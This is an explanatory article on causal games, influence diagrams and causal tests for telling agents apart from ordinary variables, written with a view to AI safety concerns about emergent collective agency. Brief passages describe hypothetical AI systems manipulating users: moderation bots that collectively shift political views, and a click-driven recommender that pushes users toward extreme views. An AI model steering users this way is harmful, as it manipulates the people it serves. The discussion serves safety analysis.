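# Causal games and collective agency: testing whether a group of AI systems acts as one agent

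## What are influence diagrams and causal games?

Collective agency is the capacity of a group to act as a single decision-maker, possibly with aims that none of its members has. Philosophers have long debated when a group of people has it. AI safety researchers have taken up the question because AI systems now interact, and several simple systems might together behave like one agent with goals that nobody gave it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) calls such a group a "super-agent" and proposes a mathematical account of when one exists. The account is based on causal games, which are diagrams of interacting decision-makers in which arrows stand for cause and effect.

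Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss this worry in more detail in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. A single termite cannot build a mound, and it would be odd to say that it is trying to, but treating the colony as if it aims to build one predicts its behavior very well. Their hypothetical AI example is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only raises engagement or filters out unwanted content, but together they could steadily push users' political views in one direction. They call discussion of such effects "necessarily quite speculative", and in early 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

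Not everyone expects many AI systems to form an agent together. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing tasks, and held that such a collection is not equivalent to an agent maximising a utility (a numerical score of how good an outcome is for the agent). But he said that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needed further study. To find those conditions, researchers need a criterion for agency that a group can fail. Everyday talk of what a country "wants" does not provide one. Hammond and colleagues, like Jørgensen and colleagues, ascribe goals to a group only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The hardest predictions are about what the group would do if its circumstances changed, and these require a causal model.

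### Causal models and interventions

Suppose a firm makes gadgets to order at a cost of 4 each and charges either 10 or 6. Half the customers are keen and value a gadget at 12; the other half are lukewarm and value it at 8. The firm cannot see which kind of customer it faces. The customer knows her own taste, sees the price and decides whether to buy. If she buys, the firm's profit is the price minus 4, and her surplus is the gadget's value to her minus the price.

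| | Price 10 | Price 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Keen customer buys | profit 6, surplus 2 | profit 2, surplus 6 |
| Lukewarm customer buys | profit 6, surplus −2 | profit 2, surplus 2 |
| Customer does not buy | profit 0, surplus 0 | profit 0, surplus 0 |

The graph of this situation has five nodes: taste, price, purchase, profit and surplus. Arrows run from taste and price to purchase, from price and purchase to profit, and from taste, price and purchase to surplus. No arrow runs from taste to price.

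Suppose for now that both parties follow fixed rules. The firm always charges 10, and the customer buys whenever the gadget is worth more to her than it costs. The situation is then a structural causal model, a set of variables each computed from its causes and a noise term: X = f(causes of X, noise of X). The noise terms are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness in the model. Here the only noise term that varies is the coin toss that determines the customer's taste. In the basic version, the arrows from causes to effects never form a loop.

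An intervention is a change to a variable from outside the system. A hard intervention fixes the variable at a value, which cuts the arrows leading into it and leaves every other function unchanged. A soft intervention changes how the variable depends on its causes. Observing a variable's value and setting it can lead to quite different conclusions. Anyone who buys at 10 must be keen, so the average surplus among buyers is 2. If the warehouse ships a gadget to every customer by mistake and bills them all, half of the recipients are lukewarm and the average surplus is 0. A forced purchase is not evidence about taste, because setting a variable cannot alter anything upstream of it.

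Because the model separates functions from noise, we can also use it to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a case already observed. For example, a customer who refused the gadget at a price of 10 must be lukewarm. If we hold that fixed and recompute with a price of 6, she buys the gadget with a surplus of 2.

### Decisions, utilities and equilibrium

A model that gives agents fixed habits leaves out their strategic choices. Influence diagrams, which Howard and Matheson described in 1984, include these choices for a single decision-maker by not fixing the decisions in advance. Koller and Milch extended the diagrams to several agents in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001) and published the journal version under the same title in 2003.

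A multi-agent influence diagram has chance nodes (usually drawn as circles or ovals), decision nodes (squares or rectangles) and utility nodes (diamonds). Each decision or utility node belongs to a particular agent. In the example, taste is a chance node, price is the firm's decision, purchase is the customer's decision, profit is the firm's utility and surplus is the customer's. An arrow into a decision node, called an information edge, marks something the agent observes before acting. The arrows from taste and price into purchase show that the customer observes both before deciding, and there is no arrow from taste to price because the firm sets the price without observing taste.

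Jørgensen and colleagues depart from this convention in one respect. They treat a utility as a function of the other variables and do not give it a node in the formal model, because two agents may care about the same quantity in opposite ways. For example, one may want many bicycles in the world and the other may want few. Their utilities are then logically related, and an arrow between them would misrepresent that relation as causal.

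A decision rule is a function from what an agent observes at a decision to the action it takes, or to a probability for each action. An agent's policy is the set of its decision rules. The firm observes nothing, so its rule is a price or a probability for each price. The customer's rule must cover each of the four combinations of taste and price, so there are sixteen possible rules without randomising. Once every decision has a rule, the decision nodes behave like chance nodes, and the probability of any complete outcome is the product of the probabilities at each node given its parents. Each agent's expected utility is the average of its total utility across outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

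A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's expected utility given everyone else's policies. If r is the agent's policy and s is the other agents' policies, then r is a best response to s if EU(r, s) ≥ EU(r′, s) for every alternative r′. If the customer buys whenever the gadget is worth more to her than the price, the firm sells half the time at a price of 10, for an expected profit of 3, and every time at a price of 6, for a profit of 2, so its best response is to charge 10.

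When every agent's policy is a best response to the others', the policies form a Nash equilibrium. The pair just described is one, with an expected surplus of 1 for the customer. In another, the customer refuses a price of 10 whatever her taste and accepts 6, so the firm does best to charge 6. Because the firm never charges 10, refusing that price never reduces her surplus, and her expected surplus rises to 4. But a keen customer who did face a price of 10 would gain 2 by accepting, so her threat to refuse it is not credible. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) extends subgame perfection, the standard refinement that removes equilibria of this kind, to these diagrams.

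Game theorists could analyse all of this long before 2001 with game trees, which branch at every move. The main advantage of Koller and Milch's diagrams is that they are often more compact. In their example, many landowners along a new road decide in turn what to build, each seeing only the neighbouring plots to the north. The diagram grows in proportion to the number of owners, whereas the game tree grows exponentially. Analysts can also use the diagram to work out which agents need to know which other agents' rules to choose well, and so split some large games into smaller ones. For instance, the firm needs to know how the customer will respond to its price, but the customer sees the price and doesn't need to know how the firm chose it. Where a game tree is naturally lopsided, however, a naive diagram can be exponentially larger than the tree.

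### Making the arrows causal

In Koller and Milch's diagrams, an arrow between two variables that are not decisions need only represent a statistical dependence. That is enough for computing equilibria, but it doesn't guarantee correct predictions about what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable. To provide that guarantee, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes a causal model, valid under interventions, whatever decision rules the agents adopt. Heckerman and Shachter had earlier proposed joining causal modelling to decision analysis, and other researchers had developed causal influence diagrams for one agent, but neither line of work emphasised strategic interaction.

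Hammond and colleagues also gave each variable an extra parent, called a mechanism variable, which represents how the variable depends on its causes. The variables in the situation itself (taste, price, purchase, profit and surplus) are called object-level variables. The mechanism variable for taste is the share of keen customers; for profit, it is the formula "price minus 4 if there is a sale"; for a decision, it is the decision rule. A causal model that includes the mechanism variables and the dependencies among them is called a mechanised model.

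Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the rest alone. Games violate this assumption. A firm chooses its pricing rule based on how many customers are keen and how customers respond to prices, so the model has arrows from those mechanism variables to the firm's decision rule. The causal definition of an agent builds on this sensitivity of decision rules to other mechanisms. To complete the model, the modeller adds a rationality relation for each decision, which specifies the rules the agent might adopt in each context. Best response is one such relation, and Hammond and colleagues allow for others, including ones where agents settle for a policy close to the best.

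The effect of an intervention now depends on whether it reaches the agents before or after they choose their rules. Suppose the share of keen customers falls from a half to a quarter, and the agents play the equilibrium without hollow threats. If the change comes after they choose, the firm still charges 10. It sells to one customer in four, so its expected profit drops from 3 to 1.5 and the customer's expected surplus falls from 1 to 0.5. If the change comes before they choose, the firm charges 6, because its expected profit is 2 at that price and 1.5 at 10. Everyone then buys, and the customer's expected surplus rises from 1 to 3.

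Hammond and colleagues call these post-policy and pre-policy interventions. A post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable after the game is solved, while a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable before it is solved. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose their rules, not on the order in which they move.

A pre-policy intervention can also replace a decision rule. For example, a regulator might announce in advance that the firm must pick its price by tossing a coin. No equilibrium of the original game contains such a rule, because a firm that charged each price half the time would earn more by always charging 10. The effect of the intervention therefore can't be found by searching those equilibria, but it is still definite. The customer buys whenever the price is below the gadget's worth to her, and her expected surplus is 2.5. In Hammond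 and colleagues' example, a lottery decides which workers go to university. A degree then no longer signals who is hard-working, and the firm's hiring system adapts by offering everyone a job.

A game may have several equilibria, so the answer to a causal question about it is generally a set of values, one for each outcome that the rationality relations permit. The basic mechanised model also assumes that all the agents know the game's true parameters, so the firm in the pre-policy case knows the new share of keen customers exactly. Somebody must also supply the graph, the payoffs and the assumption about how the agents choose. In *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) review work that joins causality to game theory. They find that practical applications remain limited despite the theoretical advances, and they describe working out the players' utilities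 as demanding in itself.

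## How does a causal test tell an agent's decision from an ordinary variable?

Modellers who draw a decision node in a causal game are claiming that something in the system makes a choice at that point. They often assume this without testing it, and a mistaken assumption can make a safety analysis wrong. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment to test the claim. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

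A firm that sets the most profitable price, and changes it on learning that its customers have changed, meets this definition, as the gadget seller does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it doesn't meet the definition, because it would be the same size in a wider pipe. The firm chose its price because of the price's effects, but the rock isn't that size because it blocks the pipe. Kenton and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that agents act for reasons.

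The work appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. Its abstract there, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), limits the original claim slightly: the method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and with probability 0.25 it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

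A mouse that goes right can find the cheese in two ways. It can keep its footing and find the cheese on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip and find it on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total chance of finding the cheese is 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it goes left. If the experimenter reduces q, the probability that the cheese is on the right, from 0.9 to 0.1, these totals swap and the best decision rule changes from "go right" to "go left".

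| p (mouse lands where it aims) | q (cheese on the right) | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

In general, aiming right beats aiming left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so right is best when p and q are both above a half or both below it. On very slippery ice (p = 0.25) with the cheese probably on the right, the mouse should aim left because it will probably slip to the right.

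The object-level variables are the mouse's direction, its position and whether it gets the cheese, with an arrow from each to the next. Their mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness p and the cheese's location q. The experiment is to change p and q and see whether the decision rule changes.

The mouse can adapt only to changes it knows about, so Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of the experiment as many repeated trials. To intervene on a mechanism, the experimenter changes the ice or the cheese in every trial, which gives the mouse time to learn. To measure the decision rule, she waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled and then records what it does over many trials (strictly, infinitely many). An object-level intervention changes only one trial after the behaviour has settled, so a mouse that learns only from earlier trials can't adapt to it.

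Kenton and colleagues also show how a learning process can produce a mechanised model. Their example is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The program's policy in round two depends on the option and the reward in round one, and that reward depended on how rewards worked in that round (the reward mechanism). If we leave the first round's option and reward out of the graph, it has a direct arrow from the first-round reward mechanism to the second-round policy. We then merge the two rounds' reward mechanisms into one node and the two policies into another, which gives a model in which the policy responds to how rewards work.

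### From experiments to a diagram

The first of the procedure's two algorithms finds the arrows between variables. It takes two variables, X and Y, fixes all the others by intervention and varies X. If the distribution of Y changes, the algorithm draws an arrow from X to Y. Since everything else is fixed, X can't have influenced Y through a third variable. The method works even if the arrows between mechanism variables form loops.

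In the mouse example, suppose the experimenter fixes p at 0.75 and changes q from 0.9 to 0.1. The mouse's decision rule flips, so there is an arrow from the cheese's location to the rule. Fixing q at 0.9 and changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 also flips the rule, so there is an arrow from the ice's slipperiness to the rule. No arrows run the other way, because retraining the mouse doesn't change the ice or move the cheese.

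In the comments on *Discovering Agents*, zac_kenton's forum post (2022) announcing the paper, a reader asked how much computation this would take. Kenton replied that he thought the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, which is roughly how the number of pairs grows. But the algorithm may have to test each pair at every combination of values of the remaining variables, and their number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

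Arrows into a decision rule don't by themselves show what the agent's goal is. The mouse adapts to the ice as well as to the cheese, but it cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. To test whether a variable matters to the agent in itself or only through its effects, the experimenter cuts the variable off from those effects. She changes the mechanism of each variable it directly affects, so that these variables no longer respond to any of their direct causes. She does this before the agent settles on its decision rule, so the agent can take the cut into account.

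Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V terminal if it meets two conditions:

- The mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W after the experimenter cuts W off from its effects.
- The mechanism of V stops responding to the mechanism of W if the experimenter cuts V off from its effects.

If the first condition holds, W matters for its own sake and not just for its effects. If the second holds, V adapts because of its own effects.

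The arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's decision rule meets both conditions. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there are no effects to cut and the mouse goes on responding. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its direction, left and right become equally good, and the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese's location. The arrow from the ice's slipperiness fails the first condition. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese nine times in ten wherever it ends up, the mouse's position no longer matters, so it stops adapting to the ice.

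The second algorithm turns these results into a game graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of it. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. In the mouse example, the algorithm labels the mouse's direction a decision, the cheese a utility and the position a chance node, and assigns the decision and the utility to one agent.

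Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure to several other systems. In a chain where X causes Y and Y causes Z, with no arrows between the mechanisms, it finds no agents. It finds two agents in an actor-critic learner, a system in which one component picks actions and another scores them. In a third example, a program makes two decisions in turn, and a human may override either of them. Both decision rules respond to the same utility through terminal arrows, so the procedure assigns them to one agent. The rules also respond to how the human overrides decisions, because ignoring the overrides would generally lower the agent's utility.

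Kenton and colleagues' example of a content recommender shows why the second condition for terminal arrows is needed. A recommender that earns utility from clicks may push users towards extreme views, because extreme users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the utility should instead be the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In the game graph for this design, the recommender has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. But engineers usually build such predictors from past click data, so if users started reacting differently to recommendations, the predictor would change, which would change the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, on this reading, the recommender does influence users in a goal-directed way.

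The procedure correctly classifies the predictor's output as an ordinary variable, even though the predictor adapts to users. The predicted number of clicks has no effects in the model, so cutting it off from its effects changes nothing, and its formula still depends on how users react. The arrow into the formula therefore fails the second condition.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct game graph of any causal game that satisfies five assumptions.

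1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, causal paths from decisions to utilities connect everything that belongs to it, and no two agents share a utility. The algorithm needs this to work out which decisions belong to which agent. If one agent made two unconnected sets of choices, no experiment could distinguish it from two agents.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent then plays a best response in every situation it could face, including situations that its own play would normally avoid. This guarantees that a change in what is best shows up as a change in behaviour. It also means that agents find out about the interventions.
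3. Agents break ties between equally good rules in a fixed order. Otherwise the mouse might switch from right to left at p = 0.5 for no reason, and the experimenter would wrongly infer that something had moved it.
4. Only decisions have terminal arrows leading into their mechanisms. This prevents the algorithm from labelling an ordinary variable as a decision.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way. This guarantees that she can set up an experiment that exposes each decision and each utility.

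The proof describes such an experiment for a decision and one of the agent's utilities, joined by a causal path. The experimenter makes each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision, which is either 0 or 1. Nothing else depends on the decision. The agent chooses 1. When the experimenter reverses the last link, the agent chooses 0, so its decision rule responds to the utility's mechanism. She then cuts the decision off from its effects. All rules now give the same expected utility, and because the agent breaks ties in a fixed order, its rule stops responding to that mechanism. The arrow from the utility's mechanism to the decision rule is therefore terminal.

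The proof that the algorithm never labels a chance node as a decision is much shorter, because the result follows almost immediately from the fourth assumption. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that everything that adapts for the sake of its effects is an agent, and shows that the algorithm then labels the nodes correctly. This is reasonable for anyone who accepts Kenton and colleagues' definition, but it gives someone who thinks agency also requires planning or self-awareness no reason to accept that definition.

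The procedure can find a decision under weaker conditions, though it may then also produce false positives. The model must include one of the agent's utilities, or a variable on the path to one, that matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that the policy can respond to. A failure to adapt therefore isn't conclusive by itself. If the experimenter moves q only from 0.9 to 0.6, the mouse should still go right, so the experimenter can't distinguish a perfectly rational mouse from a rock.

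Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive. If two agents share a utility, the procedure wrongly merges them into one. It can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's choice affects Bob's utility but not her own, and Bob's choice affects both utilities. Bob's best rule may depend on Ann's, so Ann could gain by adopting a rule that leads Bob to treat her well. But the theorem assumes that agents take each other's rules as given when they choose their own, which rules out this strategy. The procedure therefore labels both Ann's choice and her utility as chance nodes.

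### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. A finished thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is too cold, and the room will get colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. So the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test.

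Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. They count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the trained policy. The policy is frozen after training, so it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, whereas training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. They admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they think it's an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

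Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, doubted that this gives a procedure for identifying agents. In a comment on zac_kenton's post, he argued that the definition works well once someone has sorted the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but that physical systems don't come with their variables already sorted. He doubted that there are objectively right answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex is a policy, or whether an ant fights because something in it represents a wish to save its queen. In his view, the definition mainly clarifies how hard it is to identify agents.

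Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the method relies on this division, but pointed out that repeated games naturally have one, as in the bandit example. He replied that humans would have evolved different reflexes under other conditions, so he traced reflexes to "an agentic decision by evolution", much as a thermostat inherits agency from its designers. He also suggested a category of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would probably qualify, because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Everitt described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

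Another commenter on *Discovering Agents* objected that most readers think of an agent as a physical thing, not as a thing plus its history. The commenter also questioned using repeated games to separate object-level variables from mechanisms. People can change their whole policy in response to a single event, and others may anticipate this. A model of such people would need arrows from object-level variables to mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues' models don't allow such arrows, and their first algorithm returns an error if it finds one.

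Everitt's answer about reflexes makes it easy for a system to count as an agent. If a plumber cuts a stone to fit a pipe, the stone together with the plumber passes the test, because he would have cut a larger stone for a wider pipe. That result is correct, but it is a fact about the plumber. The result for a trained policy is more informative, because it predicts what will happen if developers change the environment and train again.

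But developers and regulators often want to know what a finished system will do, and the definition is limited for that purpose. It consistently classes a frozen policy as not an agent, but such a policy can still be goal-directed in practice. It can steer towards an outcome very effectively as long as its actions have the effects they had in training, and the classification does not make it any less dangerous in those conditions.

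A frozen system may also pass the test. For example, a neural network with fixed weights can change its behaviour if its inputs show that the world now works differently. We could describe this change as a new decision rule or as the old rule applied to a new observation. The network adapts its policy only under the first description.

### Judging agency from behaviour alone

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a formal test that requires no interventions. They compare two ways of describing a system. A device description gives a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it more or less rationally. They start with even odds and update on the observed behaviour using Bayes' rule:

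P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability that agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, averaged over many possible goals, and D is the corresponding average over devices. The idealised version of the test gives shorter descriptions more weight, so Kenton and colleagues summarise the idea as the question of how far a goal lets us compress a system's behaviour.

Some of Orseau and colleagues' examples come from Dennett. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo chooses moves by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it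 would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

Another test of the method used an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The four balloons were the possible goals. The possible devices reacted to the object's last move and to whatever was in front of it.

- When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions gave its path a probability over 250 million times higher than the agent descriptions did.
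- When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions did better by a factor of about 940.
- When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, the agent descriptions still did better, by a factor of nearly 100,000.
- When it moved at random for 100 steps, neither kind of description worked well, and the method gave a probability of 92% that it was a device.

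In another run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues had allowed for agents that occasionally change goals. Without that allowance, the device descriptions fitted better. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agents and devices the observer considers possible. Orseau and colleagues accept this, calling the probability subjective and their definition of agency relative.

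Kenton and colleagues raise two problems with this approach. First, a system with only a few possible behaviours leaves almost nothing to compress. The mouse's choice between left and right takes one bit to write down, and no description in terms of goals can be shorter. Second, the approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent because the rock is the ideal size for stopping the water. The causal test handles both cases, because even a simple policy such as the mouse's can change when circumstances do, while the rock stays the same.

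The second criticism is less serious for long and varied records of behaviour. If we watch an object reach the same balloon from many starting points and around many arrangements of walls, we can see it adapting, and a description of it as a device would have to be very complicated to fit the same behaviour. An experimenter has to intervene mainly when the observed situations don't vary enough. Orseau and colleagues' method is also much easier to apply than the causal test because it requires only observation. It produces a degree of confidence, while the causal test produces a diagram.

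The two approaches differ most clearly on frozen policies. Orseau and colleagues' approach strongly favors describing AlphaGo's policy network in terms of goals, but under the causal definition the network isn't an agent unless we include its training. The goal-based approach is better for predicting the network's next move in an ordinary game of Go. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, assuming that the network wants to win would lead to the wrong prediction until someone retrained it.

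### Agents relative to a utility

Any behaviour is compatible with many utilities. A constant utility, which gives every outcome the same score, makes every decision rule a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every variable is therefore an agent with a constant utility. This description yields no substantial predictions, so it never yields a false one.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define agency relative to a utility and a rationality relation. A variable is an agent relative to these if the relation permits its decision rule in every context, meaning every complete setting of all the other mechanisms. For the mouse to be an agent that seeks cheese and plays best responses, its rule must be optimal at every combination of p and q, not just at 0.75 and 0.9. Kenton and colleagues use experiments to identify which variables are utilities, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues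 start from a proposed utility and check whether the behaviour fits it.

They also define a non-trivial agent as one whose behaviour, given what it observes, differs between at least two contexts. This excludes empty cases such as the rock, which is the same size in every context and so is at best a trivial agent.

Taken literally, this definition is broader than Kenton and colleagues' test, because it doesn't require the behaviour to change for the sake of the utility. The recommender's click predictor changes when users' habits change. If the predictor is assigned a constant utility, every formula it could use is a best response, so the definition counts it as a non-trivial agent. The second condition for terminal arrows excludes it, because the predictor would change in the same way even if its predictions had no effects.

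## What happens when several decision rules adapt to one another?

The mouse on the ice adapts to cheese that doesn't adapt in return. In a game with several agents, each agent's best decision rule may depend on the rules the others are choosing. Koller and Milch define a decision D as strategically relying on another decision D′ if changing only the rule at D′ can make an optimal rule at D no longer optimal. The rule at D′ is then strategically relevant to D, because whoever decides at D needs to know it to choose well.

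### The tree killer

In Koller and Milch's main example, Alice is thinking of building a patio, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks her view of the ocean. She can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob can't tell whether Alice has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build. She knows by then whether the doctor has come, but she can't see how healthy the tree is.

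Alice's decision about the poison relies on Bob's rule, because the tree's chance of dying depends on whether Bob would call the doctor to a sick tree. Bob's decision doesn't rely on Alice's rule, because he can see whether the tree is sick, and the cause of the sickness doesn't affect whether the tree will die.

To see how this helps in solving the game, suppose that poison costs Alice 1 in effort and makes the tree sick half the time, and that the tree otherwise stays healthy and survives. A sick tree dies with probability 0.8 without the doctor and 0.2 with him. The tree is worth 10 to Bob, and the doctor charges 3. The patio is worth 10 to Alice if the tree dies and loses her 2 if it survives. We can now find the three rules in turn:

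1. **Bob's rule.** The doctor raises a sick tree's chance of survival by 0.6, which is worth 6 to Bob and costs him 3. He calls the doctor if the tree is sick and not otherwise.
2. **Alice's rule for the patio.** If she has poisoned the tree and the doctor comes, she can infer that it is sick. The patio is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4, so she builds. In every other case that can arise the tree is healthy, so she doesn't.
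3. **Alice's rule for the poison.** Poisoning the tree gives her an even chance of gaining 0.4, which is worth 0.2 and doesn't cover the effort. She leaves the tree alone.

If the doctor charged 7, Bob would never call him. A poisoned tree would then die with probability 0.4, so the patio would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 to Alice. After paying for the poison she would still gain 1.8, so she would poison the tree and build. The doctor's fee changes what Alice does, even though she never pays it, because it changes Bob's rule.

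### Finding strategic relevance from the diagram

Koller and Milch also gave a test, called s-reachability, that finds these dependences from the graph alone, without any payoffs or probabilities. To test whether decision D relies on decision D′, the analyst does the following:

1. Add a new parent to D′, which represents the choice of rule there.
2. Find the utilities of the agent deciding at D that lie downstream of D. Its decision can't affect any others.
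3. Treat the action at D, and everything the agent observes before choosing it, as known.
4. Check whether information can still pass from the new parent to the direct causes of those utilities. If it can, D′ is s-reachable from D.

Information passes along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the variable in the middle is known. When two arrows point into the same variable, information passes between the two causes only if that variable, or something downstream of it, is known.

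The path from Alice's choice of poisoning rule to the tree's death runs through the tree's sickness. Bob observes the sickness, which blocks the path for his decision. The path from Bob's rule to the tree's death runs through the doctor's visit. Alice observes nothing on this path before she decides about the poison, so it is open for her decision.

Alice's patio decision also depends on Bob's rule, even though she already knows whether the doctor has come. Bob's rule and the tree's health both affect whether the doctor visits, so knowing the rule helps her work out whether the tree is sick. If Bob called the doctor every spring whether or not the tree was sick, a visit would not be evidence of sickness.

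The test never misses a dependence, because if D′ isn't s-reachable from D, D doesn't rely on D′ in any game with that graph. If D′ is s-reachable, D relies on it in at least one game with that graph, but the numbers in a particular game may cancel the effect. For example, Alice would have no reason to care when Bob called the doctor if the treatment made no difference and she had no patio to plan. Koller and Milch show that the time needed to test every pair of decisions grows with the square of the number of nodes.

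The order of moves is an unreliable guide to whether one player needs to know another's decision rule. In Koller and Milch's card game, one player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees the bet but not the card. The second player still needs to know the first player's rule, because a bet is evidence of a good card if the first player bets only on good cards, but not if they always bet. When two players move at the same time, a player whose utility doesn't depend on what the other does can ignore the other's rule.

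### Solving rules in order or together

A relevance graph has a node for each decision and an arrow for each case of strategic relevance. In Koller and Milch's 2001 paper, the arrow points from a decision to the one it relies on. Hammond and colleagues reverse it, so that it points from an influence to what it influences, as in any other causal graph.

If the graph has no cycles, the analyst can first find the best rule for a decision that relies on no other. Once that rule is fixed, the decision behaves like a chance node, and the analyst moves on to a decision that relies only on those already solved. We solved the tree-killer game this way.

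If the graph contains a cycle, no decision in the cycle can be solved first. The analyst then divides the graph into strongly connected components, which are groups of decisions that all rely on one another, directly or through a chain. The analyst has to solve the decisions within a component together, but can still solve the components one at a time. Koller and Milch turn each component into a game tree and solve it by standard methods. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) adds a technique that uses further structure inside each component. In one of its examples, three decisions split into a pair and a single decision. In another, all the decisions form one component, so dividing the graph saves no work.

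*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses relevance graphs to study three ways learning agents can coordinate: the agents can organise themselves, a coordinator can send signals that influence all of them, or someone can intervene on a single agent before it settles on its strategy.

### From best responses to rationality relations

Koller and Milch's relevance graphs cover only decisions. Hammond and colleagues extended relevance to every mechanism variable, including the probabilities of chance events and the formulas for utilities. They define it in terms of rationality relations, each of which must permit at least one decision rule in each context but may permit many. A mechanism variable M is relevant to a decision rule if changing M alone can change the set of rules that the relation permits:

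r(c) ≠ r(c′) for some contexts c and c′ that differ only in M.

The mechanised model needs an arrow from M to the decision rule only in this case. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) likewise uses s-reachability to decide which arrows to draw between mechanism variables.

The arrows therefore depend on how the modeller thinks the agents choose. In the gadget example, the customer doesn't need to know the firm's pricing rule if she chooses sensibly at every price, including prices she never expects to see. But if the firm never charges 10, a keen customer's empty threat to refuse that price is also a best response. If the modeller assumes only that agents play best responses, the model has an arrow from the firm's rule to the customer's, which forms a cycle with the arrow in the other direction. Kenton and colleagues' discovery procedure avoids this cycle by assuming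 that agents choose well in every situation they could face.

Hammond and colleagues call a set of decision rules that satisfies every rationality relation at once a rational outcome. If each agent has one decision and plays best responses, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. Their job-market example has several. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university, and the firm's hiring system sees only whether the worker has a degree. A job offer is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, and loses 2 by hiring a lazy one or 1 by rejecting a hard one. There are three kinds of equilibrium:

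- Nobody goes to university, and the firm offers everyone a job. The worker's expected utility is 5.
- Half of the hard workers go and no lazy ones do. The firm hires every graduate and four-fifths of the others, and the worker's expected utility is 4.
- Everyone goes, because the firm would offer a job to someone without a degree at most three-fifths of the time. The worker's expected utility is 3.5.

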